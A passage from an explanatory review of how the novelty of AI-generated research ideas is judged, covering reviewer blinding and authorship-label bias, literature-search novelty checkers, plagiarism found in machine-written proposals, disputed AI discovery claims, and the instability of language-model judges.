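Style and length are harder to hide. Si and colleagues relied on their template, style normalisation and a manual check of the human proposals. They told the model that rewrote the proposals to change only wording and formatting, and to keep every example, clarification and data source, except that it had to replace older versions of the models Claude and LLaMA with the latest ones. This removed a possible clue to who wrote the proposal, because a language model may propose whatever models were current when its training ended.

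Length remained a clue because the rewriting was not supposed to add or remove content. The human proposals averaged 902 words and the machine proposals 1,186. If lengths in each group roughly follow a bell curve with the published spread, a judge could identify the source about 72% of the time by guessing "machine" for every proposal over 1,040 words. Reviewers probably did not count words, but they may well have noticed that some proposals were longer.

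Clues in the content are the hardest to remove. In the physics trial by Liu and colleagues, all the plans followed a one-page template, and ChatGPT had corrected the grammar of the human ones. The four expert reviewers still identified 79% of the machine plans and 72% of the human plans. They suspected a machine when a plan had a tidy five-step structure, no citations, round-number timelines or irrelevant methods. They took citations by author and year, a narrow scope and informal jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs" as signs of a person. The same feature often looked human to one reviewer and machine-made to another. One reviewer guessed "AI" partly because they had "already selected two humans".

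Someone proposing the discharge-summary idea might mention that their hospital stores drug doses in a separate system. Deleting that detail would help hide the author, but it would also remove part of the plan.

Chen and colleagues, whose student teams wrote proposals with and without AI, looked more directly for clues in the content. They took the research questions from 1,000 published papers and had GPT-4.1 describe two methods for each, one based on the published paper and one invented from the question alone. The same model wrote both descriptions, so style offered few clues to which was which. A program trained to tell these descriptions apart then correctly identified whether a student team had used AI in 66–67% of cases. The two groups of teams mostly worked on different questions, which may have affected this figure.

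### What a guess does to the score

Suppose judges guess the source of each idea correctly with probability p, and deduct d points from any idea they believe a machine wrote. They recognise a share p of the machine ideas, which lose dp points on average. They also mistake a share 1 − p of the human ideas for machine ideas, so the human ideas lose d(1 − p). The measured gap between the groups shifts against the machine ideas by the difference:

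shift = dp − d(1 − p) = d(2p − 1)

With d = 0.8 and p = 0.8, the shift is 0.48 points, more than half of the machine ideas' lead on novelty in the 2024 trial. If judges are only guessing, p is 0.5 and the shift is zero, because the deduction lowers scores by the same amount in both groups.

The factor 2p − 1 also appears in medicine. Researchers often ask patients in a drug trial to guess whether they received the drug or a placebo, and summarise the answers with Bang's blinding index. For each group of patients, the index is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones. If everyone has to guess, the index equals p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. It is about 0 if patients guess at random, 1 if all guess correctly and −1 if all guess wrongly.

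In Liu and colleagues' trial, the index was 0.58 for the machine plans and 0.44 for the human plans. When accuracy differs between the groups, the average of the two indexes, here 0.51, replaces 2p − 1 in the formula. A half-point deduction on the trial's five-point scale would therefore have lowered the machine plans by about a quarter of a point relative to the human ones. The two groups' average scores were almost equal, so a deduction of that size would have hidden a small lead for the machine plans. Nobody knows whether the reviewers made any deduction, but they could have, because they guessed the source of each plan before scoring it.

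Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of blinding. Three-quarters of these plans came from machines, so a reviewer who always guessed "machine" would have been right 75% of the time without recognising anything. That reviewer's two indexes would be 1 and −1, which average 0.

The model leaves out a lot. An unsure judge may deduct less, and a judge impressed by AI may add points, which makes d negative. If the judges who most dislike machine ideas are also the best at spotting them, multiplying the average deduction by the average accuracy will underestimate the shift.

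### How blind was the 2024 trial?

Si and colleagues tested their rewriting by asking experts to tell the machine ideas from the human ones. The experts were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. However, the researchers call the test small-scale and don't give the number of guesses where they report it, so we can calculate the uncertainty only by assuming a number.

| Number of guesses, half of them correct | 95% confidence interval for p | Largest shift in that range if d = 0.8 |
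|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27–73% | 0.36 points |
| 50 | 36–64% | 0.23 points |
| 100 | 40–60% | 0.16 points |
| 400 | 45–55% | 0.08 points |

If the experts made only 20 guesses, their true accuracy could be as high as 72%, which someone could reach by looking at length alone. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the reviewers in the main trial were blind.

A penalty for machine authorship can't explain why the machine ideas scored higher on novelty. If reviewers guessed correctly 72% of the time and deducted 0.8 points from every idea they believed was a machine's, the penalty would have cut the machine ideas' lead by 0.35 points, so their real lead would be about 1.15 points rather than 0.8. Guessing the source could have created the lead only if reviewers expected machine ideas to be original and scored them higher for it. The machine ideas' extra length might also have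 raised their scores by making them look more thorough, whether or not reviewers guessed the source.

### Experiments that change only the label

To measure d, researchers have to show different judges the same text with different labels. Haverals and Martin (2026) did this with literary style in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. The judges, 556 people and 13 language models, chose which passage in a pair better matched a given style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw reversed labels.

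| How often judges chose GPT-4's passage | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Reversed minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Human judges and language models both favoured whichever passage they believed a person had written, but the models' preference was much stronger. The same feature could count for or against a passage, depending on its label.

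Part of the effect on people may be respect for a famous author, since the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin got similar results with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tried those only on language models. The design also makes the effect look larger than a deduction from a single score would, because judges saw both labels side by side, and swapping them helped one passage while harming the other.

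*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no clear penalty for labelling short fiction as AI-written. Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one of them, attributed to a human fiction writer, to Claude, or to nobody. Among the 254 people in the main analysis, average ratings out of 7 were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant. But judging by the published spreads, the true advantage of the human label over the AI label could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6 points, so a moderate penalty is still possible.

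The label had a much clearer effect on how much work readers thought had gone into a story. They typically estimated that a story took 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human-written, and 6 minutes when the same story was labeled as AI-written. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more. An expert who thinks a research proposal took a few seconds to produce might likewise take it less seriously.

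The effect of a label also depends on how much of the work it attributes to AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section describing the authors' use of AI. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers from 0 to 10. The table compares the ratings under each statement with those under a statement that the authors had used no AI.

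| What the statement said | Change in average rating |
|---|---|
| AI helped with writing, code or research | −0.07 to +0.13, never statistically significant |
| An AI agent planned and ran the experiments, and the authors reviewed each step | Significantly lower for three of the six reviewers, by 0.11 to 0.48 |
| AI did all the work | Lower for every reviewer, by 0.22 to 4.12 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the largest penalty, 4.12 points, when the researchers asked it only for a rating. The penalty fell to 0.51 points when they had it write a review first, but the penalty from Gemini 3.1 Pro rose slightly with a review. The statement that AI did everything was the only one about AI use without an assurance that the authors took responsibility for the paper, so some of the penalty may be for missing accountability rather than for AI.

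Even the smaller penalties could affect decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that relied on one AI reviewer and accepted the 27.4% of papers it rated highest. For the three reviewers that significantly penalised the agent statement, adding it to an accepted paper raised the chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points more than reviewing the unchanged paper again would.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used machine judges in an experiment on research proposals, reported in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten language models wrote 90 proposals, and another model rewrote them using Si and colleagues' instructions. The ten models then scored proposals on Si and colleagues' review form. Each judge was told that a proposal was either its own or another model's, whether or not this was true. Calling a proposal the judge's own raised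 its novelty score by 0.24 points and its excitement score by 0.21, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The proposal's true source made no significant difference.

None of these labels mentioned a human author, so the experiment doesn't measure a penalty for machine ideas. It does show that d may differ between scales and even change sign. A human expert who believes that machines produce original but impractical ideas might also raise one score and lower another.

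### Nobody has measured the effect on expert judges of ideas

No one appears to have run an experiment in which human experts rate research ideas with randomly assigned labels, so d is unknown in that setting. There is little evidence even for finished papers. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether a statement of AI use alone changes human reviewers' ratings. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a 2025 figure of a 0.32-point drop in a manuscript's perceived quality after disclosure, and warns that such a penalty would discourage honest disclosure.

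The nearest evidence from experts concerns abstracts, and it doesn't suggest that they penalise machine-written text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) tested the effect of revealing whether a language model had helped to produce a scientific abstract. Leysen and colleagues report that machine-learning experts who knew how each abstract was produced gave higher ratings than those who had to guess, whether the abstract was written by a person, written by a model, or edited by a model. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) also ran randomised trials with scientific abstracts, and Leysen and colleagues report that decisions to accept did not depend on whether AI had generated the text.

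These results may not apply to research ideas. An abstract summarises completed work, so a reader may assume AI helped only with the wording. AI supplies the substance of a machine-generated idea, and the machine judges in the ICLR experiment penalised only that larger role.

### Remedies and their costs

Rewriting can hide an author's style, but it can also damage an idea by removing a qualification or a technical detail. The people who wrote the human ideas could check the new versions, since they know best what they meant. Setting a narrow word range would be an easy way to control for length.

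Rewriting can also make every proposal sound machine-made. If judges then suspect all the proposals equally, each proposal loses the same number of points, so the comparison between human and machine ideas is still fair, but the scores are too low. With a deduction of 0.8, a human idea that deserved a 6, roughly the standard for a conference paper, would get 5.2.

Language models may be able to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text even when human judges can't. In Liu and colleagues' trial, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly identified the source of all 32 plans. Anyone who uses language models as judges should therefore test the blinding on those models separately.

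Asking judges to guess the source takes little effort, and most trials of ideas could do it. It is best to ask after they have scored the ideas, because asking earlier draws attention to authorship. The guesses need careful interpretation, because a judge may guess "machine" simply because an idea seems poor, just as a patient in a drug trial may guess correctly because the drug has made them better. Asking judges for their reasons, as Liu and colleagues did, helps to separate a clue such as a tidy structure from a general dislike of the idea.

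The most informative design crosses the true source with the stated source, so that some human ideas carry a machine label and some machine ideas a human one. Suppose such an experiment produced these average scores:

| | Judges think a person wrote it | Judges think a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human idea | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Machine idea | 6.0 | 5.4 |

If every label were true, human and machine ideas would both score 5.4 and seem equally good. In the full table, machine ideas score 0.6 points higher under either label, and the machine label lowers any idea's score by 0.6 points.

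This design requires misleading experts, so researchers need ethical approval and should tell them the truth afterwards. It also fails if the content reveals the real source and judges stop believing the labels. Researchers can instead tell half the judges the true source and tell the other half nothing about it. This avoids false statements, but it underestimates the label effect if the uninformed judges can guess the source.

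Detecting a small effect also takes many reviews. Novelty scores in the 2024 trial had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If reviews are independent, an experiment would need about 160 for an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.8 points, but about 1,130 for an effect of 0.3. Those 1,130 reviews are nearly four times as many as the whole trial collected, and would cost about $28,000 at the $25 per review that Si and colleagues paid. Comparing each judge's scores only with that judge's other scores would somewhat reduce the number of reviews needed.

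### When authorship is evidence

Blinding also has a drawback if knowing who or what wrote an idea would help the judge assess it. Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who has doubts about AI should check the work more closely rather than rate it lower. They compare this with team research, where a reviewer should judge the data and not whether a master's student collected them.

Hiding the author from judges is right for a trial that compares ideas, but a funder also has to decide whom to trust with the money. Someone must answer for mistakes and change the plan when it fails, and a language model can't take on that responsibility. The funder therefore has good reason to ask who will run the project, but the answer doesn't affect whether the idea is new. Its panel could score the idea without knowing the author, then learn who the author is and record any change in score with the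 reason for it.

A better argument for treating machine ideas differently is that they may contain hidden copying. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of machine ideas and 5% of human ideas copy an earlier paper, and that a copy deserves 1 for novelty where an original idea would get 6. A judge who can't check for copying will overrate each copy by 5 points, and so will overrate machine ideas by an average of 5 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.75 points more than human ones. Deducting 0.75 points from every machine idea would remove this average difference, but it would be unfair to the 80% that are original.

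If the judge can run a search that finds 90% of copies, only about 2.4% of the machine ideas and 0.5% of the human ideas that pass it are still copies. The justified deduction then falls to about 0.1 points. A judge who suspects that a machine wrote an idea should therefore search the literature before taking off any points.

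## Searching the literature for earlier versions of an idea

One earlier paper containing the same idea shows that the idea isn't new, however highly a panel rates its novelty. Assessing novelty therefore mostly means searching the literature. The assessor breaks the idea into parts, retrieves papers that might contain them, ranks those papers by how close they are to the idea, and decides whether any of them anticipates it.

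Breaking the idea up matters because its closest relatives may be in different fields. For the discharge-summary idea, three separate searches would make sense.

| Part of the idea | What to search for | What the search would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing medication errors in discharge summaries | Hospital studies of other safeguards |
| Mechanism | Checking a draft by answering questions without looking at it | Chain-of-Verification |
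| Evaluation | Pharmacists counting errors in machine-written summaries | Tests of other systems for writing summaries |

A student who searched only for the purpose would probably find nothing but medical papers and conclude that the method was new.

### The Idea Novelty Checker

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* describes a system, the Idea Novelty Checker, that automates the whole process.

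1. The language model GPT-4o turns the idea into search terms and likely paper titles, and looks them up in Semantic Scholar, a large database of academic papers. A second search uses the full text of the idea to find similar passages of about 500 words. If the idea grew out of particular papers, the system also collects papers related to those.
2. A program converts the idea and each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's.
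3. GPT-4o reorders the 100 papers. Those that match the idea in purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application come first, followed by those that share its field and purpose, and then by weaker matches. The top ten go forward.
4. GPT-4o compares the idea with the titles and abstracts of those ten papers and answers "novel" or "not novel", with reasons. Its instructions include 15 examples already labelled by experts.

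The experts were two of the system's developers. When they first labelled ideas, they sometimes relied on papers they remembered rather than the ones supplied. In a second round they used only the supplied papers, and their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed about eight of the 51 ideas, and in four of those, one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper.

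On 32 test ideas, the checker matched the experts' label 81% of the time. The instructions that Si and colleagues wrote for their novelty filter scored 78% with the same model. The developers describe this as about 13% higher agreement, after correcting for chance, but the difference is one idea. The same two people supplied the examples and the correct answers, which favours the checker. Every method also received the same ten papers, so the comparison tested only the last step.

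A separate test of the search used 58 ideas known not to be new, most of them taken from published papers. The full system recognised 90% of them as not new. When the developers replaced the ranking in step 3 with one based on general relevance, the figure fell to 14%, and with keyword search alone it was 5%. The two rankings had about eight of their ten papers in common, so the one or two that differed were presumably often the ones that showed an idea wasn't new. The test contained no new ideas, though, so it can't show how often the full system would wrongly reject one.

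### Thirteen experts told to look for copying

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers showcased by the developers of the AI Scientist, an early system that automates research from idea to paper. For the new proposals, each expert named a topic they knew well, received five proposals on it and chose three.

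The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method corresponds to a part of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the earlier papers' authors to ask whether they agreed.

The authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%), seven of them direct copies. Adding six cases in which the team could not reach the authors brings the total to 36%. The published counts imply that authors who replied lowered the scores of another six documents to 2 or 3, so about a third of the accusations they checked did not hold up. If the unanswered accusations were equally reliable, the true total would be about 16 documents, or 32%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the confirmed share is wide, from about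 14% to 37%.

Five of the confirmed cases were among the 14 documents that developers had chosen to show off their systems. One of the five, generated by Si and colleagues' system, proposed a method for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Each part of the method corresponded to a part of a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues but had a different name. For example, the proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected. Lin and colleagues agreed that the method was theirs.

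"Plagiarism" may be the wrong word for some of these cases, since a model could arrive at a simple method without copying it. Whether the model copied matters for assigning blame, but either way the idea isn't historically new in Boden's sense.

Si and colleagues' system had a filter that checked whether each proposal had already appeared in the literature. It searched Semantic Scholar until it had found 100 papers or completed ten rounds, picked the ten most relevant papers, and had the model compare the proposal with each one. This filter discarded only about 1% of proposals.

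### Why searching and rating give different answers

In the 2024 blind trial, experts had rated ideas from the same system as more novel than human ideas. Reviewers mostly judge novelty by the papers they remember, and low scores took more effort than high ones because the trial's form required reviewers who gave a low score to name similar work. Gupta and Pruthi's experts, by contrast, were supposed to keep looking until they found a source or ran out of time.

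People who expect copying will also see some that isn't there, as the lowered scores suggest. Suppose 20% of proposals are copies. Reviewers who notice a quarter of the copies and make no false accusations will report that 5% are copies. Given the same proposals, searchers who find 80% of the copies but wrongly accuse 10% of the original proposals will report 24%, made up of 16% that are copies and 8% that are original.

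Gupta and Pruthi did not put any human proposals through the same search, so we don't know whether 24% is higher than the rate for researchers. People also repeat earlier work, as reviewers of some NeurIPS papers found. The experiment needs a control group of human proposals, and the experts should not know which proposals came from people. If the human rate were 10%, about 110 proposals from each source would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

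### Finding one paper among thousands

Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers, then measured how often a language model detected the copying.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Most failures came from the search. If Claude recognises 88.8% of copies when it has the source, its 51.3% success rate implies that the search found the source only about 58% of the time. The academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies the team tested them on. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so a program that always answered "copied" would have scored 100%.

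Newer search methods do better, at least on full papers. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams searched a collection of 100,000 papers for the sources of 200 machine-written papers, each merged from two to four real ones. A standard keyword method, which gives more weight to rare words, placed 58% of the sources in its top ten results, and a method based only on embeddings placed 45%. The winning team combined the two approaches and searched with one sentence at a time, which worked better than using longer passages. The team's method found 85% of the sources in the top ten and 96% in the top 100.

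Keywords worked well because paraphrases often keep technical terms. But the organisers had selected papers that still contained traceable clues, and a full paper contains many more technical terms than a two-page proposal. The gap between 85% and 96% suggests that passing only ten papers to a judge, as the Idea Novelty Checker does, may leave out sources the search has found.

### How research agents make the check

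Systems that generate and test their own ideas usually check them for novelty, but their methods differ widely. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 17 systems. Some search the literature and discard any idea too close to an earlier paper. ResearchAgent has a model rate originality from 1 to 5 without a new search, AI-Researcher has a model pick the most novel of five ideas with its search tools switched off, and Agent Laboratory doesn't check novelty before running experiments.

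The team tested seven existing checks, and one of their own called ClaimNov, for two kinds of error. To see whether a check misses copies, they rewrote each of 95 recent conference papers as a proposal in four ways, ranging from a light change of voice to a complete restructuring. Each of the 380 disguised proposals came with up to 20 papers for comparison, including the original. To see whether a check wrongly flags new ideas, the team removed the original and ran the check again, since the proposal should now pass.

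To test whether a check rejects good ideas, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 ideas from papers published in 2025. They selected 400 ideas for which a second model found at least one of the idea's contributions in later papers and none in the earlier ones. A useful check should accept these ideas.

| Check | Copies rejected | Copies rejected with the original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
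|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| AI Scientist | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoResearchClaw (keyword overlap) | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

ResearchAgent rejected almost every later-published idea, while ScholarEval, a system for scoring ideas, rejected nothing. Neither has a built-in pass mark, so the team had to choose one, and a different choice might have improved the results.

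Si and colleagues' filter discarded about 1% of proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's study but nearly everything here. The procedure was essentially the same, except that this time a newer model made the decision and the comparison papers were closely related ones chosen in advance. Nobody has tested which change mattered more. Developers who upgrade the model behind a novelty filter should evidently test the filter again.

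ClaimNov splits a proposal into one to four claims, finds similar claims of the same type in earlier papers, and rates how fully each one covers the new claim, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (fully covered). With the ratings e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on sorted from highest to lowest, it calculates

coverage = (e₁ + e₂ ÷ 2 + e₃ ÷ 4 + …) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 2 + 1 ÷ 4 + …)

and defines the claim's novelty as 1 minus its coverage. This is a strange way to measure novelty. If one of ten papers contains the entire claim and the other nine are unrelated, coverage is about 0.5, so the claim still counts as half new. Fortunately, the score doesn't decide the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the list of matching claims and gives the final verdict, and this caught more copies than the score alone (367 against 349).

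Checking claims separately is most useful when an idea is partly new. The team inserted one contribution from a known paper into each of 100 later-published ideas. ClaimNov passed 91 of these mixed proposals, CoI-Agent passed 76, and Si and colleagues' filter passed none. Someone trying to improve a proposal needs to know which paper it overlaps with at least as much as they need a verdict, but ClaimNov ranked that paper first for only 25 of the 100 proposals. A plain keyword ranking did so for 74.

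Partial overlap is common in good human research too. Liu, Zhao and colleagues collected 160 conference submissions in which a reviewer said that an earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. The conference accepted 62 of them. These cases don't show how often people repeat earlier work, because the team selected only papers that had drawn this criticism.

The audit provides little evidence about searching, because the original paper was always among the 20 or so supplied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the disguised proposals and judged them, so it may have found its own rewording easier to match to the original. ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent on whole proposals is not statistically clear after accounting for the same papers appearing several times.

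### Erdős problems and an old conjecture

Experts can overlook earlier work even in mathematics, where a problem is usually stated precisely and has either been solved or not. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published.

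The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but it was also a success for machine search, because GPT-5 had found papers that the person keeping the list had missed. The mistake was to treat the list as a complete search of the literature. Checking the literature matters more now that AI systems are solving several old Erdős problems a month, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. This established that the result was correct, but the evidence that it was new came from the problem's history. The conjecture was famous and specialists had been trying to settle it since 1946, so they would almost certainly have noticed a published answer. A published answer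 to an obscure problem could more easily go unnoticed.

Most research ideas address relatively obscure problems. For example, few people have looked for earlier versions of a checking procedure for discharge summaries, and the problem has no agreed statement to search for.

### A discovery that someone may have made before

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". About 950 agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and wrote reports on 20 candidate systems. One candidate combined a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long series of DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR,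 the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody knows what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished work described the same thing as Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could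 not prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more human guidance and prior knowledge than the company's account suggests.

According to The New York Times, Anthropic has said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team cannot read them. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues acknowledge no earlier discovery of the system in the abstract of the company's paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They cite records of the agents' sessions as evidence that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, so the company's claim to novelty depends on the repeats and the partner gene.

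Dated drafts could show whether Mestre had the finding first, but as Recul notes, outsiders can't yet compare his work with Anthropic's. Whether the agents found the pattern for themselves is a separate question, and the session records are better evidence on that. Both accounts could be true, since two groups searching similar data can find the same thing. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them. His comments support Mestre's doubts about how independent the search was, but they aren't evidence that anyone used Mestre's drafts.

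A literature search cannot find private dissertation drafts, rejected grant proposals, internal company research or papers still under review. Failed experiments are a particular problem because researchers often don't publish them, so an idea can look new even though several people have tried it and given up.

### What a failed search is worth

The previous section's calculation about hidden copying assumed a search that finds 90% of copies. The searches in Gupta and Pruthi's test found 51% and 69%. If 24% of proposals are copies and the search never rejects an original one, the share of copies among the proposals that pass is

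0.24 × (1 − 0.51) ÷ (0.24 × (1 − 0.51) + 0.76) ≈ 13%

with the weaker search and about 9% with the stronger one. Passing the search makes an idea more likely to be new, but one passing proposal in eight to eleven would still be a copy.

If a search missed a paper because the paper uses different words for the idea, repeating the search will probably miss it again. It is better to search for the mechanism without naming the application, try the vocabulary of a neighbouring field, or ask a specialist who would recognise the method under another name. For an expensive project, one could also write to researchers who published the closest work, since they may know of unpublished attempts.

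Assessors should also report which parts of the idea they compared with which papers. For the discharge-summary idea, "novel" is much less useful than "We searched Semantic Scholar on 5 December 2026 for the purpose, mechanism and evaluation separately. The closest paper was Chain-of-Verification, which uses the same mechanism for general factual questions." A reviewer who knows of a closer paper can then name it, and a funder can decide whether moving a known method into hospitals is new enough to pay for.

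## Language models as judges of novelty

After a literature search, someone has to decide whether the papers it found already contain the idea. Researchers with thousands of machine-generated ideas to check often leave this decision to a language model. Some give the model the related papers, while others show it only the idea and ask whether it is new.

### How researchers build and test a machine judge

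The simplest machine judge is a language model given a page of instructions and an idea to assess. The instructions in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) are fairly typical. The model must act as a senior reviewer for an AI conference and assess only novelty. An idea counts as novel if it introduces a new approach, combines existing ones in a non-trivial way, or extends one to an unexplored problem. Haphazard combinations of common methods don't count. The model explains its reasoning, then answers 1 for novel or 0 for not novel.

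The builder also has to decide whether the model judges ideas one at a time or in pairs, how long it reasons, whether it sees related papers, and how many times to ask it. Some judges work in stages. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, by Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, describes one that first extracts a paper's content, then finds and summarises related work, and finally compares the two.

Testing a judge requires right answers to compare its judgements with. *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications* (2025) takes pairs of papers and assumes that the more recent one is more novel. This method needs no reviewers, but it would rank a routine paper from 2024 above a breakthrough from 2014, and a judge could do well just by recognising recent topics. Most other tests rely on the opinions of human experts.

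### One sentence changed most of the verdicts

Sternlicht's team took its answers from the published reviews of papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the passages in which a reviewer called a paper's contribution original or unoriginal. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, the conference accepted it, and its average rating was in the top tenth for its research area. For the less novel group, the team reversed every condition. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The judges saw only the abstracts, without results.

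The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas to see how judges handle machine ideas. The model received only the name of a research area, such as "generative models", and had one attempt at each idea. The team paired each machine idea with a novel human idea from the same area.

Six models then chose the more novel idea in each pair. Each model judged every pair six times, three times in each order, and the idea with more votes won. The table shows how often the judges chose the idea from the novel group, with ties counted as wrong.

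| Judge | Two human ideas, standard instructions | Human and machine idea, standard instructions | Same mixed pairs, "Which did reviewers judge novel?" | Same mixed pairs, "Which is novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 39.6% | 60.4% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 63.0% | 92.2% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5% | 86.4% | 100% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8% | 63.0% | 79.2% | 56.5% |
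| GPT-5.2 | 83.8% | 76.0% | 81.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.1% | 77.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The prompts for the last two columns differ by little more than one sentence. In one, the judge reads that conference reviewers considered only one of the two ideas novel, and has to say which. The other asks which idea is novel without mentioning reviewers. Leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points. It then chose the machine idea in 76 pairs and the human idea in 63, with 15 ties.

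A test on human papers alone would have missed most of this. When both ideas were human, GPT-5.4 dropped only about 7 points under the same change, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 21. A developer who tested both judges only on human papers would have picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, even though it was less steady on machine ideas.

### Does the result depend on the labels?

GPT-5.4 gave the expected answer for 144 of the 154 mixed pairs with one wording and for 63 with the other. Its verdict differed between the two wordings on 86 pairs. That count doesn't depend on the labels, so the judge is unstable regardless of which ideas are really more novel.

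The two questions are not quite equivalent, since a judge might predict that reviewers would favour the less novel idea. But that would explain the different results only if the judge predicted this for about half of the pairs. A researcher could reasonably use either wording to measure novelty, and the results would depend heavily on which one they chose. The wording about reviewers also contained a false statement in the mixed pairs, because no reviewer had seen the machine ideas.

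The accuracy figures depend on the labels, and for the mixed pairs, Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every machine idea was less novel than the human ideas. That assumption is plausible because the human ideas came from highly rated papers that reviewers had praised as original, while the machine ideas came from an older model with no access to the literature.

To check the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from a machine. These were all 21 mixed pairs on which Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to choose the human idea under the standard instructions, four of its errors on ideas from a newer model, and five pairs it had judged correctly. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the machine ideas novel. So for each of the 154 original pairs, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the professor agreed with the label.

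This is good evidence for the labels, though it comes from one person, who may have recognised some of the machine ideas. A judge could also do well on this test without assessing novelty. The novel papers had high overall ratings, so a judge that recognised good research in general would often choose them. In the mixed pairs, a judge could pick the idea that looked more like a real conference paper. That might partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 got every pair right when the question mentioned reviewers.

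The team rewrote every idea as a short statement of purpose and mechanism to try to remove clues in the style. The gap between GPT-5.4's two results grew to 68 points, so style probably doesn't explain the instability. But rewriting can't remove clues in the content.

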